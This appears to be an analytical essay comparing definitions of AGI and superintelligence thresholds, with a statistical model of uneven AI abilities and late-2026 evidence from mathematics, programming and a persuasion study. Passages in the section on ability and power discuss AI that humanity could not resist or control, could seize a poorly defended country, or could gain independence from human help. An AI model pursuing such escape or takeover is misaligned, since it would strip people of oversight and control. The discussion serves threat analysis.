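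Equal time and equal cost are the natural default for minimal superintelligence, since the ceiling on each task also assumes equal resources. But the cost rule can change the verdict even when the system's abilities stay the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload is falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a year later the twenty copies would cost $15,000 and the system would pass on equal terms. A fivefold disagreement about the cost limit would change the date the threshold is reached by about fourteen months.

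Greenblatt originally required TEDAI to cost half as much as human experts, but he dropped that rule because a system's usefulness could cause it to fail. Once AI outperforms the experts, their wages should fall and the price of computing should rise, until employers hardly care which they use. One remedy he suggests is to compare costs using the wages and computing prices that would have been expected if AI had not automated any work.

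### The engineer who knows the plant

An engineer who has run the same chemical plant for fifteen years knows which valve sticks in cold weather, which alarm to ignore and which supplier lies about delivery dates. Much of this is not written down, so an AI that knew far more chemistry and engineering might still run the plant worse on its first day. Many plants, offices and laboratories have someone like this, and under a strict task-by-task rule any one of these people could keep a system below the threshold.

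A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised this objection using the example of engineers deep in the supply chain for computer chips. AI might need a month of learning with the engineer's help before it could automate such a job. People may not bother to do this for every minor job, so TEDAI could arrive long after AI seemed as smart as top experts and was beating them at all the most important tasks. The commenter considered borrowing a rule from the researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, which counts tasks that are "readily" automatable. As the commenter recalled it, a task qualifies if organizations would profit from adapting AI to it and could do so within a year. But a year seemed too long to the commenter, because the milestones might be only months apart.

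Greenblatt accepted that his definition had left this open. He now uses the term for AI that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert, putting aside narrow experience that is very specific to the job. Under this definition, the engineer's knowledge of the sticking valve no longer counts against the AI.

The amendment solves the problem of the plant, but it needs a boundary, because all expertise comes from experience. An exchange under Ngo's post shows that this boundary is hard to draw. A commenter had spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and could then answer questions about it almost instantly. The physicist Ed Witten could likewise give snap answers about string theory from intuitions built up over many years. Ngo replied that it is unfair to test an AI on the specific questions an expert has been studying,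 and that the fair test would be to have it spend a month developing a new lidar. The commenter suggested asking Witten to choose a question that no AI could answer, so that nobody could accuse the tester of cherry-picking. Ngo answered that an AI could likewise choose a question that no human could answer in one second.

One possible test is whether the knowledge would still be useful if the expert changed jobs. The AI has to beat the engineer's understanding of distillation, which would help her at any plant, but not her knowledge of the sticking valve, which would be useless elsewhere. Witten's intuitions about string theory count as expertise, however private they are, because they would still be useful at any other university.

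The fairest test would be to send the AI and a top outside engineer to a plant that is new to both, with the same access to its records and staff for the same length of time. This would still test the ability to learn a job, which a definition that ignored experience might miss. The AI could read fifteen years of maintenance logs in an afternoon, but it would have to wait as long as the engineer to see how the plant runs in the first hard frost.

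Under this rule, the threshold no longer means that AI does every existing job better than the person who now has it. The strict version, which does require this, is the relevant one for an owner deciding whether to replace the engineer next Monday. The two versions may not differ for long, though. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI's memory can be copied along with its code, and separate copies could learn a thousand plants in the same month. This assumes that the plants' owners let them in and that the engineers are willing to teach them.

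### Better equipped or more intelligent?

Some critics would say that even a system that passed all these tests would be better equipped than people, not more intelligent, just as a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but isn't considered a superior mind. On this view, the system would do the same kind of thinking as people, but with more memory, faster processing and the ability to share what it learns between copies.

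Greenblatt himself expects something close to this. He guesses that TEDAI would generally feel "roughly as smart as a top human expert" and would pull ahead across virtually all domains through its other advantages. Under a definition based on performance, a lead that comes from speed or memory counts as much as any other. The practical effects of that lead, such as winning a lawsuit, are the same whichever word the critics prefer.

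The distinction is also hard to apply consistently. Better working memory and processing speed raise a person's score on standard IQ tests, so it would be odd to treat the same qualities in a computer as equipment rather than intelligence.

The distinction between faster thinking and better thinking also may not hold when the difference in speed is very large. Yampolskiy lists tasks that narrow AI could already do in 2020 and that he thinks people could never learn to do efficiently, such as telling from a retinal image whether someone smokes. In principle, a person could do this by working through the program's arithmetic on paper. But if the program needed five billion multiplications per image, and each took ten seconds by hand, one image would take more than 1,500 years.

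Knowing why a system beats an expert helps predict where else it will do well. If it beats a litigator only because it reads faster, its advantage should shrink when the court allows more time. A tester could check this by repeating the comparison and giving the litigator ten times as long. If the litigator catches up, the system's lead came mostly from speed, and the tester shouldn't expect the same lead on problems where people already have all the time they need.

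## Lower and higher thresholds compared

Most definitions of advanced AI specify whom a system must match or beat, by how much, and on what share of tasks. They have the form

*S(t)* ≥ *R(t)* + *m* on at least a share *p* of tasks,

where *R(t)* is the score of some reference person or group and *m* is the margin. For minimal superintelligence, *R(t)* is the human best, any *m* above zero will do, and *p* is 100 percent of the tasks where a lead is possible.

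Definitions of this form can be ranked only roughly, by how much ability a system would probably need to meet each one. They have no single order because different systems can meet different definitions. For example, one system might outperform every expert by a huge margin on 95 percent of tasks and trail them on the rest, while another slightly outperforms every expert on all tasks. Only the first would meet a definition that requires a large margin, and only the second would meet one that requires a lead on every task.

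### Levels that require no lead over experts

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI", a grade from an earlier framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google. The ADM+S Centre's *What is AI superintelligence?* lists the framework's six grades as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman.

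A definition's threshold depends on whose median it uses. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, summarizes the Morris framework in terms of the median *skilled* human. A system could read chest X-rays far better than the median adult, who can't read them, and still be no use to a hospital, because the median radiologist reads them well. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which METR also quotes, requires AGI to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it doesn't specify which humans, and "most" could leave out nearly half of the work.

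Full automation of AI research requires much more skill in a much narrower area. *Takeoff Forecast*, published with the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario AI 2027, describes a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the best human researcher's job, only faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. One level below is a "superhuman coder", which only has to match the best programmer on AI research tasks. A system could reach either level and still be worse than people at divorce law. Greenblatt thinks full automation of AI research will probably come before TEDAI, because TEDAI also requires fixing every remaining weakness relative to people, such as poor vision.

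Greenblatt measures progress toward that point by comparing an AI company that has the AI with the same company without it, rather than comparing the AI to any particular person. A "3x AI" helps the company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees work three times faster would, assuming the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries. This makes the level easier to connect to the speed of research, but it gives little information about whether the AI could do unrelated work, such as writing a good sermon.

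Anthony Aguirre's "full AGI" is far more demanding. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes it as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the top human level. Such a system could run a company without help or oversight. The essay lists two grades of general-purpose AI below full AGI. "Human-competitive" AI performs at the average human level, while "expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks at expert level but has limited autonomy and occasionally makes dumb mistakes.

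Aguirre's level, full AGI, requires only a tie with the best expert, while minimal superintelligence must outperform every expert wherever that is possible. Full AGI must also work autonomously, which minimal superintelligence need not do unless the task requires it. A system that writes better briefs than any litigator could still meet the standard for minimal superintelligence in brief-writing, even if a clerk has to start it each morning.

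A system that equals human experts at every task but beats none of them is hard to classify. It doesn't meet the minimal definition, because on every task some human is at least as good. But Genewein and colleagues remark that expert-level performance across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. There is a good case for this, since no person comes close to such breadth. The system could notice that a problem in cancer research resembles one that metallurgists have already solved, and then do expert work in both fields.

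In practice, systems that match the experts may rarely stop there. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power, including thinking speed, working memory and exact copying. If the score on a task includes speed, a system whose work is only as good as an expert's will usually score higher than the expert. A machine could therefore go from matching the experts to beating them just by moving to faster chips.

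### Levels just above the best expert

Greenblatt's TEDAI must strictly dominate top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, within limits on speed and cost. The AI Futures Project borrowed the term, spelling it TED-AI, but defines it in its forecasting model as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make that testable, the project says a system qualifies if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. Because doing all of those jobs at once might require more chips than exist, the system only has to be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

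In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, who work on that project, described top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as *better* than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Within two years, the definition had changed from requiring strict superiority to requiring equality and back again, and the share of jobs had varied between 95 percent and all of them. This could matter for policy. Rodriguez and Cox discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal in which countries regulate their own AI companies, check on each other, and pause AI development at TED-AI. Inspectors would need to know whether an AI must be able to do the last 5 percent of jobs to qualify.

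Counting jobs is also stricter than counting tasks. A job usually combines many tasks, and the AI must do all of them to automate it fully. Suppose each job consists of 20 tasks and the AI fails at a random 1 percent of tasks. It could then fully automate only about 82 percent of jobs, because 0.99^20 is about 0.82. To reach 95 percent of jobs, it would have to succeed at about 99.7 percent of tasks. Real failures are unlikely to be random. If most came from poor vision, they would cluster in jobs that depend on seeing, and the rest of the economy would be easier to automate than this calculation suggests.

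In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, Newman sets a looser threshold, the point where AI begins to modestly exceed human capability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. He has in mind complex, open-ended work such as designing better AI, so crosswords and chess problems wouldn't count. He doesn't specify which humans the AI must exceed. If he means typical professionals, AI could reach his threshold well before it outperforms the best expert in each field.

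The top grade of the Morris framework is probably the closest published match to minimal superintelligence. According to METR, a "Superhuman" system outperforms 100 percent of skilled humans, which means it must beat the best expert, but by no particular margin. Read literally, this grade would also require a system to outperform experts at tic-tac-toe. The minimal definition doesn't require this, because it is impossible.

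Other definitions also require AI to beat the best humans, but only in a single field. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) defines its subject as machine intelligence that surpasses the best humans across virtually all disciplines of computer security, under realistic conditions that include incomplete information, limited resources and opponents who adapt. The paper quotes Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds", but uses only "surpasses" in its own definition. Such a system would need only the same small margin over the best humans as a minimal superintelligence, and might know nothing about other fields, such as medicine.

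### How much is "much better"?

Some definitions require AI to outperform humans by a larger margin than the minimal level does. Greenblatt uses "very generally superhuman" for AI that greatly dominates humans in virtually all cognitive tasks and is faster. He says this level is much less precise than TEDAI and it is very hard to say much about such systems.

The AI Futures Project has tried to replace the adverb with a number. The *Takeoff Forecast* described a superintelligent AI researcher as "vastly better" than the best human at AI research. The AI 2027 scenario itself was more specific. As Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes it, a fictional system called Agent-5 has a lead in AI research over the best human genius that is double the genius's own lead over an ordinary researcher at a top lab. The project's forecasting model now extends that rule to general ability. A superintelligence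 must be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If *M(t)* is the median professional's score, this means

*S(t)* ≥ *H(t)* + 2 × (*H(t)* − *M(t)*).

Chess ratings illustrate the size of this margin. Suppose the best human player has a rating of 2850 and the median professional has 2500. The human lead is 350 points, so the machine needs a lead of twice that, 700 points, for a rating of 3550. In 100 games against the best human, it would score about 98 points on average, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A machine rated 2851, just above the minimal threshold, would average just over 50.

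The result depends heavily on who the median professional is. Professions differ in size and in how strictly they select their members, so the margin would be larger in some than in others. The AI Futures Project therefore imagines giving professional training in the task to everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, and uses the median of that group. If such training brought the median test-taker to a chess rating of only 2000, the machine would need a rating of 4550. Even if it never lost, it could draw only about one in 9,000 games against the human champion. A perfect player might fail that test, since a strong human could draw by chance more often than that.

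Fixed margins cause a wider problem on tasks where the best experts already score close to the maximum. If the best doctor diagnoses 95 percent of cases correctly and the median doctor 80 percent, a system that beat the best doctor by twice that gap would have to be right 125 percent of the time. A different scale can avoid the impossible number, such as the standard deviations from the median that the AI Futures Project uses for research skill, but the system could still improve on the best doctor in at most 5 percent of cases. The minimal definition needs exceptions only for tasks where no lead is possible, while a definition with a large margin also needs them for every task where only a small lead is possible, and there may be many of these. The phrase "virtually all" allows some exceptions, but nobody knows whether it allows enough.

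Newman raises the possibility that AI might beat every expert at the most important tasks, such as running a company, without ever being "vastly" better at them. Computers beat people at multiplication by an astronomical factor, but he compares their advantage at chess to that of an assault rifle over a musket. The lead may shrink further as problems become more complex and open-ended, because the number of possibilities grows too fast for extra intelligence to help much. Newman was writing when GPT-4 was a leading model, and he thought it was too soon to tell. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near the human level unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together.

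### One expert or ten thousand

Other definitions keep the margin small but replace the individual expert with a group. The clearest example is Genewein and colleagues' standard for ASI, which uses tens of thousands of coordinated experts and a ten-year limit. Over the decade, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the machine would have to do better in about one year. Genewein and colleagues compare a group of this size to a specialized research field or a large corporation.

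A group of experts can never score lower than its best member would with the same time and tools, because it can give that member the whole problem. On some tasks it would hardly score higher. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an internet chess game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. A perfectly coordinated crowd would have done better by letting its strongest player decide, but it would then have played only as well as that one person. Groups gain far more when the work can be divided, as in testing thousands of drug candidates or searching an operating system for security flaws.

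Aguirre sets superintelligence at a similar level. In his table of levels, it must far surpass human capabilities across all domains and outperform collective human expertise, whether in generality, quality, speed or some combination. A system only slightly better than every individual expert would count as full AGI under this definition. As a "bare baseline" for superintelligence, he suggests picturing many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, that run at 100 times human speed and coordinate extremely well. He writes that such systems could supplant "companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole".

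*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* requires a system at its highest grade to outperform groups of experts, keep improving itself at an increasing rate, and score near the top of the scale's measures of coordination and of skill in controlling a body. Testers can compare the system with the best existing software instead of human experts. A system that outperformed every research institute on Earth would still miss the highest grade if it had stopped improving or couldn't control a robot.

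The difference between beating one expert and beating a group may be smaller than it looks, because copies of an AI can work as a group. Suppose each copy of a system is slightly better than the best expert, and its owner can run a million copies. If the copies coordinate as well as people do, they should outperform 20,000 experts on most work that can be divided. This would take more chips and good organization, but not a more intelligent model. Genewein and colleagues' definition allows for this, since a single ASI may consist of millions of instances. They also list large groups of AI systems as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. In the AI 2027 scenario, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank and work almost as one mind.

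Newman expects copying to have diminishing returns, because most members of a project staffed by a million Einsteins would be doing routine work or waiting for experimental results. Large groups of humans have the same problem, however, and the copies only need to be less affected by it than 20,000 people would be. Newman expects AI to have some advantages here. Copies might share memories directly, and a team could duplicate a member whose rare skill everyone was waiting for.

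Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter standard called "human obsolescence", which a system meets if adding a large group of humans would barely change its performance. This extends Yudkowsky's "efficient" grade from one domain to general ability. Chess engines reached that grade about ten years after they began always beating people, so the standard could be much higher than outperforming people. They decided against it partly because the name is misleading, since someone would still have to want the system's results even if people could add nothing to its thinking.

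Greenblatt uses similar language for a lower level, TEDAI, which he introduced to mark the point when human cognitive labor is totally obsolete. A commenter objected that TEDAI can cost up to five times as much as a person, so people could keep the jobs they do more cheaply even if their skills were obsolete.

### Ability and power

Some thresholds are defined by AI's effect on the world, so a test score can't show that a system has reached them. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI with at least as large an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. According to Aguirre, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Under that definition, a mediocre system with a billion customers could count as AGI even if a brilliant system that never left the laboratory did not.

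Raemon's "overwhelming superintelligence", which humanity could not resist, is the most important threshold of this kind. A commenter on Raemon's post objected to the term because whether an AI can overwhelm people depends on the world as well as on the AI. The same system might take control of a country with weak computer security but fail in one where trusted AI systems guarded the networks. Raemon considered this dependence an advantage of the term, because to prevent an unfriendly AI from being able to overwhelm humanity, people can either keep AI below that level or make civilization harder to overwhelm.

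The commenter used "galaxy-brained superintelligence" for a narrower level, at which controlling the AI is basically hopeless whatever precautions people take. Raemon agreed that this was close to the original meaning. The distinction is useful because AI might gain the upper hand without being much more intelligent than people. Another commenter pointed out that people have taken over much of the world many times while being smarter than those around them in only a few ways. Humanity also rarely acts together, so an AI that could never defeat a united world might still defeat the fraction of it that noticed in time.

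Another proposed threshold is "independence-gaining" AGI, meaning AI that could obtain energy, hardware and everything else it needs without further human help. How intelligent such a system must be depends on the technology available to it. With an internet connection, it might earn money from intellectual work and order circuit boards by mail. With only the technology of the 1800s, it would have to mine coal and build a steam engine to power a mechanical computer, which requires far more ability.

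Minimal superintelligence avoids this dependence because it is defined by scores compared under fixed conditions. Researchers could therefore test for it, at least in principle, but the result wouldn't show how much power a system has. A machine that beats every expert but runs on one isolated computer is minimally superintelligent, even though it might influence almost nothing.

One LessWrong commenter argues for a higher threshold for ASI, technological maturity, which is roughly the point at which a civilization has developed nearly all the technology that physics allows. On this view, AI that can do every job is closer to AGI, and the milestone for AGI is the ability to continue technological progress indefinitely without people, however slowly. Technological maturity is a fixed endpoint that doesn't move as human experts improve. But it is a poor measure of how intelligent a particular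 system is, because it describes what a civilization has achieved, and a civilization of patient, ordinary minds might achieve the same thing after ten thousand years.

The theoretical limit is AIXI, a mathematically defined agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. No computer can run AIXI, so real systems can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialized system may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

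### Who gets to keep the word?

The same few words are used for all these levels, and the meaning of "superintelligence" is the most disputed. Bostrom gave the best-known definition of its strong sense, which requires AI to greatly exceed human performance. He repeated it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), a report with Vincent Müller on their survey of expert opinion.

Some people want to keep that meaning. In the discussion under Raemon's post, one commenter asked why anyone would give up the plain word so quickly when standard references still define it in Bostrom's way. The commenter couldn't recall anyone using it, until very recently, for AI that beats most people at some tasks, a standard that Deep Blue and even a pocket calculator would meet. Another argued that the strong sense also matches what people hear in the word, since Superman is much stronger than the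 strongest man. A third thought that serious researchers shouldn't change their vocabulary every time marketers or people on social media misuse a term.

Raemon would rather let people use "superintelligence" loosely. They need to talk about many kinds of AI, including systems that are somewhat general and somewhat superhuman, and they will use the obvious word for them. Raemon thinks anyone who wants to protect a specific concept should give it a clunky name that nobody will use casually. Raemon's post uses such a name, "Carefully Controlled Moderate Superintelligences", for AI near the minimal level. If most safety researchers end up studying weak superintelligence, insisting that the word always means something overwhelming would make even technical conversations tiresome.

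The AI Futures Project keeps "AGI" for loose references to a group of milestones and uses narrower terms, such as TED-AI, for its forecasts. An awkward name only partly protects a term from shifts in meaning, however. Few people outside the field have ever used "TED-AI", but its definition still changed among the specialists who did.

The US government also adopted the weak sense on September 29, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to *Intelligence(s) rebranded* (Thorne, 2026), the order gives the new term the same scope as the old one, so a spam filter that counted as AI before the order would now count as super intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using "AI" in December. It also quoted a technology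 executive, Guy Zidkia, who defined superintelligence as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field", without mentioning a large margin.

A critic could reject all of this vocabulary. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), written after Trump promoted the new term at the United Nations, argues that warnings about rogue minds and utopian promises both rely on broken metaphors, which distort how people understand computer systems and divert public concern. That is a fair complaint about the word used alone. It applies less to a definition that names the people, the tasks and the margin, because anyone can check a system against that definition without picturing a mind.

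Raemon's position seems more practical. Defenders of the strong sense are right about its history, but they can't stop companies, journalists and governments from using the word in other ways. The best definition also depends on its purpose. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, distinguishes technological, sociotechnical and regulatory purposes. A forecaster can accept "virtually all tasks" and settle unclear cases afterward, while a regulator needs to know before an inspection which tasks count. No single meaning of "superintelligence" would serve both, so each would still have to state which level they meant.

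### The thresholds in order

The table lists the levels roughly from least to most demanding. Adjacent levels could easily change places, particularly those that differ in breadth.

| Threshold | Who must be matched or beaten | By how much | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Median human | A match is enough | Most cognitive tasks |
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland and colleagues) | A team of the best human researchers | Enough for a company to prefer the AI | AI research only |
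| Intermediate superintelligence (Newman) | Humans, without saying which | Modestly | Almost all economically meaningful tasks |
| Full AGI (Aguirre) | Top experts | A match is enough | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| TEDAI (Greenblatt) | Top experts | Any margin | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| "Superhuman" (Morris and colleagues) | Every skilled human | Any margin | A broad range of non-physical tasks |
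| **Minimal superintelligence** | Every human expert | Any margin | Every cognitive task where a lead is possible |
| Very generally superhuman AI (Greenblatt) | Humans | Greatly | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI (AI Futures Project) | Best humans | Twice the best human's lead over the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years | Any margin, in about a tenth of the time | Virtually all tasks |
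| Superintelligence (Aguirre) | Collective human expertise | Far | All domains |
| Overwhelming superintelligence (Raemon) | Humanity as a whole | Enough that humanity could not resist | No list of tasks; depends on the state of the world |
| Technological maturity | Nobody; the standard is what physics allows | Not applicable | Nearly all possible technology |
| AIXI | Every possible agent, on average | No agent can score higher | All computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones |

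## Uneven abilities and where AI stood in December 2026

A system crosses the minimal threshold when it first beats the experts at its worst task. By then, it may have been beating them at most other tasks for years. "Minimal" therefore describes its lead on that worst task, and its lead on a typical task could be very large.

The argument for this has three premises:

1. The threshold requires a lead on every task where a lead is possible.
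2. AI's lead over the best human differs widely from task to task.
3. AI keeps improving on the tasks where it already leads while it catches up on the rest.

The first premise is part of the definition, and it means that the date depends on the task AI is weakest at. The second has held for every general-purpose system so far. The third is less certain. If AI stopped improving at each task soon after passing the experts, its performance on the weak tasks could catch up, and it would cross the threshold with small leads everywhere. Newman suggests that AI may never be vastly better than people at complex, open-ended work, which would keep its leads on those tasks small.

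### A model with a thousand tasks

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and the system's leads over the human best follow a bell curve, each independent of the others. A negative lead means that a human is still ahead. If the median lead is *μ* and the standard deviation is *σ*, the lowest of 1,000 leads is on average about 3.2 standard deviations below the middle:

lowest lead ≈ *μ* − 3.2*σ*.

When *μ* reaches 3.2*σ*, the system's lead is zero on its worst task, but 3.2 standard deviations on the median task and at least one standard deviation on about 986 of the 1,000 tasks.

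| Share of tasks on which the system must lead | Median lead when it gets there |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 95% | 1.6*σ* |
| 99% | 2.3*σ* |
| All 1,000 | 3.2*σ* |

If the median lead grew by one standard deviation a year, AI would need almost a year after taking the lead on the first 990 tasks to take it on the last ten. A definition that requires "virtually all" tasks could therefore be met much earlier than one that requires all of them. Dividing work into more tasks also delays the date, but the delay grows slowly. The gap between the lowest lead and the median is about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 tasks, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

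An AI's leads on real tasks are correlated, since a system that reasons better tends to do better at almost everything. If the leads on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variation is shared by all the tasks, and only the other half separates the weakest task from the middle. The gap shrinks to 3.2 × √0.5, or about 2.3 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 1 standard deviation.

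Weaknesses may also come in groups. If the 1,000 tasks formed 20 groups of 50, and the tasks within each group rose and fell together, there would be only 20 independent leads, and the lowest would be about 1.9 standard deviations below the middle. But a single weakness, such as misreading cluttered images, could reduce the AI's lead on 50 tasks at once.

Developers can also train a system on the tasks it does badly. If they brought the worst 50 tasks up to the level of the next worst, the gap would fall from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.6. But developers often train systems on tasks that are profitable or whose answers a computer can check, and AI may already be strong at those. If that widened the spread of leads by 50%, the gap would grow to 4.9 of the original standard deviations.

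The model doesn't show how large a standard deviation is in practice. If it were one point on a 100-point scale, a system crossing the threshold would lead by only about three points on the median task, which is too little to call "far ahead". The real distribution may also have a longer tail than a bell curve, with AI much weaker on a few tasks than on the rest. In that case, AI would overtake experts on the last task even later, and its leads elsewhere would be even larger by then.

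### Would such a system seem smarter than an expert?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* made the weakest-task argument in terms of cost. AI that did every task at half the human price would not be very impressive, the commenter wrote, because companies spend far less on computing than on people. Even if each dollar of computing produced two dollars' worth of mental work, people would still earn most of the income from it. In the commenter's view, TEDAI is impressive because its costs would be uneven. If AI costs five times as much as an expert on its worst task, it must be far superhuman on most others.

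In the model above, suppose that the cost of AI relative to an expert varies by a factor of four for each standard deviation. If AI costs five times as much as the expert on the worst of 1,000 tasks, which is about 3.2 standard deviations from the median, then on the median task it costs 5 ÷ 4^3.2, or about 6 percent of what the expert charges.

The commenter therefore doubted Greenblatt's guess that TEDAI would feel roughly as smart as a top human expert, and expected it to feel much smarter in more than half of all domains, with surprising weaknesses in a few. It might also seem brilliant before it was good at the work, since in many fields it is easier to train a system to seem smart than to do a good job.

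Greenblatt's guess could still be right if the AI's other advantages help about equally everywhere. A system that thinks no better than an expert could lead on every task if it ran many fast copies that worked well together. The commenter asked whether Greenblatt had something like this in mind, but expected those advantages not to help much in the weakest domains. Greenblatt's later decision to exclude narrow, job-specific experience also makes his guess more plausible, because it removes many of the tasks where AI would be furthest behind. In the model, ignoring the worst 1 percent of tasks reduces the median lead at the crossing from 3.2 to 2.3 standard deviations.

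### Strange intelligence

Some philosophers doubt that AI will ever catch up on its weakest tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. Intelligence is more general when it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" because people know its pattern of strengths and weaknesses well, and AI "strange" because it can combine superhuman insight with errors that almost no person would make, sometimes within a single field.

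Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally recognizes such pictures gets it wrong. Critics have taken this as proof that the program never understood the pictures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the program responds consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Optical illusions also fool people, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, one absurd mistake doesn't show that an AI system is unintelligent.

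Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as human brains and AI have different architectures. They therefore consider a system that is extremely capable but uneven much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. If they are right, AI might never become minimally superintelligent, however powerful it became.

The argument supports lasting unevenness better than it supports lasting human advantages. AI and people will probably make different mistakes because their architectures differ, but that alone doesn't show that people will always do better at something. A system's abilities could be very uneven and still all be above the human level. Chess engines, for example, work very differently from human brains, yet by about 2016 human advice no longer improved their play.

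### Mathematics, programming and long projects

By December 2026, AI had clearly outperformed human experts on some famous mathematical problems. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November.

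AI was also close to a perfect score on FrontierMath, a well-known set of very difficult math problems with answers that a computer can check. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reported that models had reached 94 percent by September. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters, but had predicted only 32 percent by the end of the year.

These results are strong evidence that AI leads at proving theorems, because the best mathematicians had worked on some of the same problems for decades without success. They are weaker evidence of how well AI does the rest of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking or explaining a new idea to students, each of which could count as a separate task.

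Scores were lower in programming when success depended on human judgment. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades a change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Maintainers also reject changes written by good programmers, so this score doesn't show that human programmers were still ahead. Finding the best human score would require giving top programmers the same assignments and having the same people judge the results. The mathematics and programming tests may not be equally hard, so the difference between 94 and 49.1 percent doesn't measure how much better AI was at mathematics.

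Long projects were a more likely weakness. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but a year-long project also requires remembering why the team rejected an idea months earlier, and getting better at the job. Language models generally stop changing when their training ends, so an agent then learns a job mostly from the documents in front of it, files it can search, and notes it writes and later rereads. These methods were improving, but they were still a poor substitute for the way a person learns during months in a job.

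A weakness in learning would affect nearly every long job, so these jobs would resemble the group of 50 related tasks in the model. The weakness could keep AI below the threshold even if AI led on almost every short task, and a single advance in learning might then let AI outperform experts on many tasks at once. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues did not think AI could yet replace the best human AI researchers. If they were right, no system was minimally superintelligent.

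### Persuasion

The most careful comparison between AI and top human experts concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a person who argued for it. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

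AI did better than every human group, even though the human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also earned a bonus that depended on how persuasive they were compared with the AI.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
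|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterward, they used about 54 percent more factual claims, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in their persuasiveness.

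The minimal threshold compares AI with the best individual rather than a group average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 below the AI's. Because each person had at most a few dozen conversations, the method pulled individual estimates toward the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's by the usual standard, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone's true effect had equaled the AI's.

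The AI won mainly because it could write so much. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

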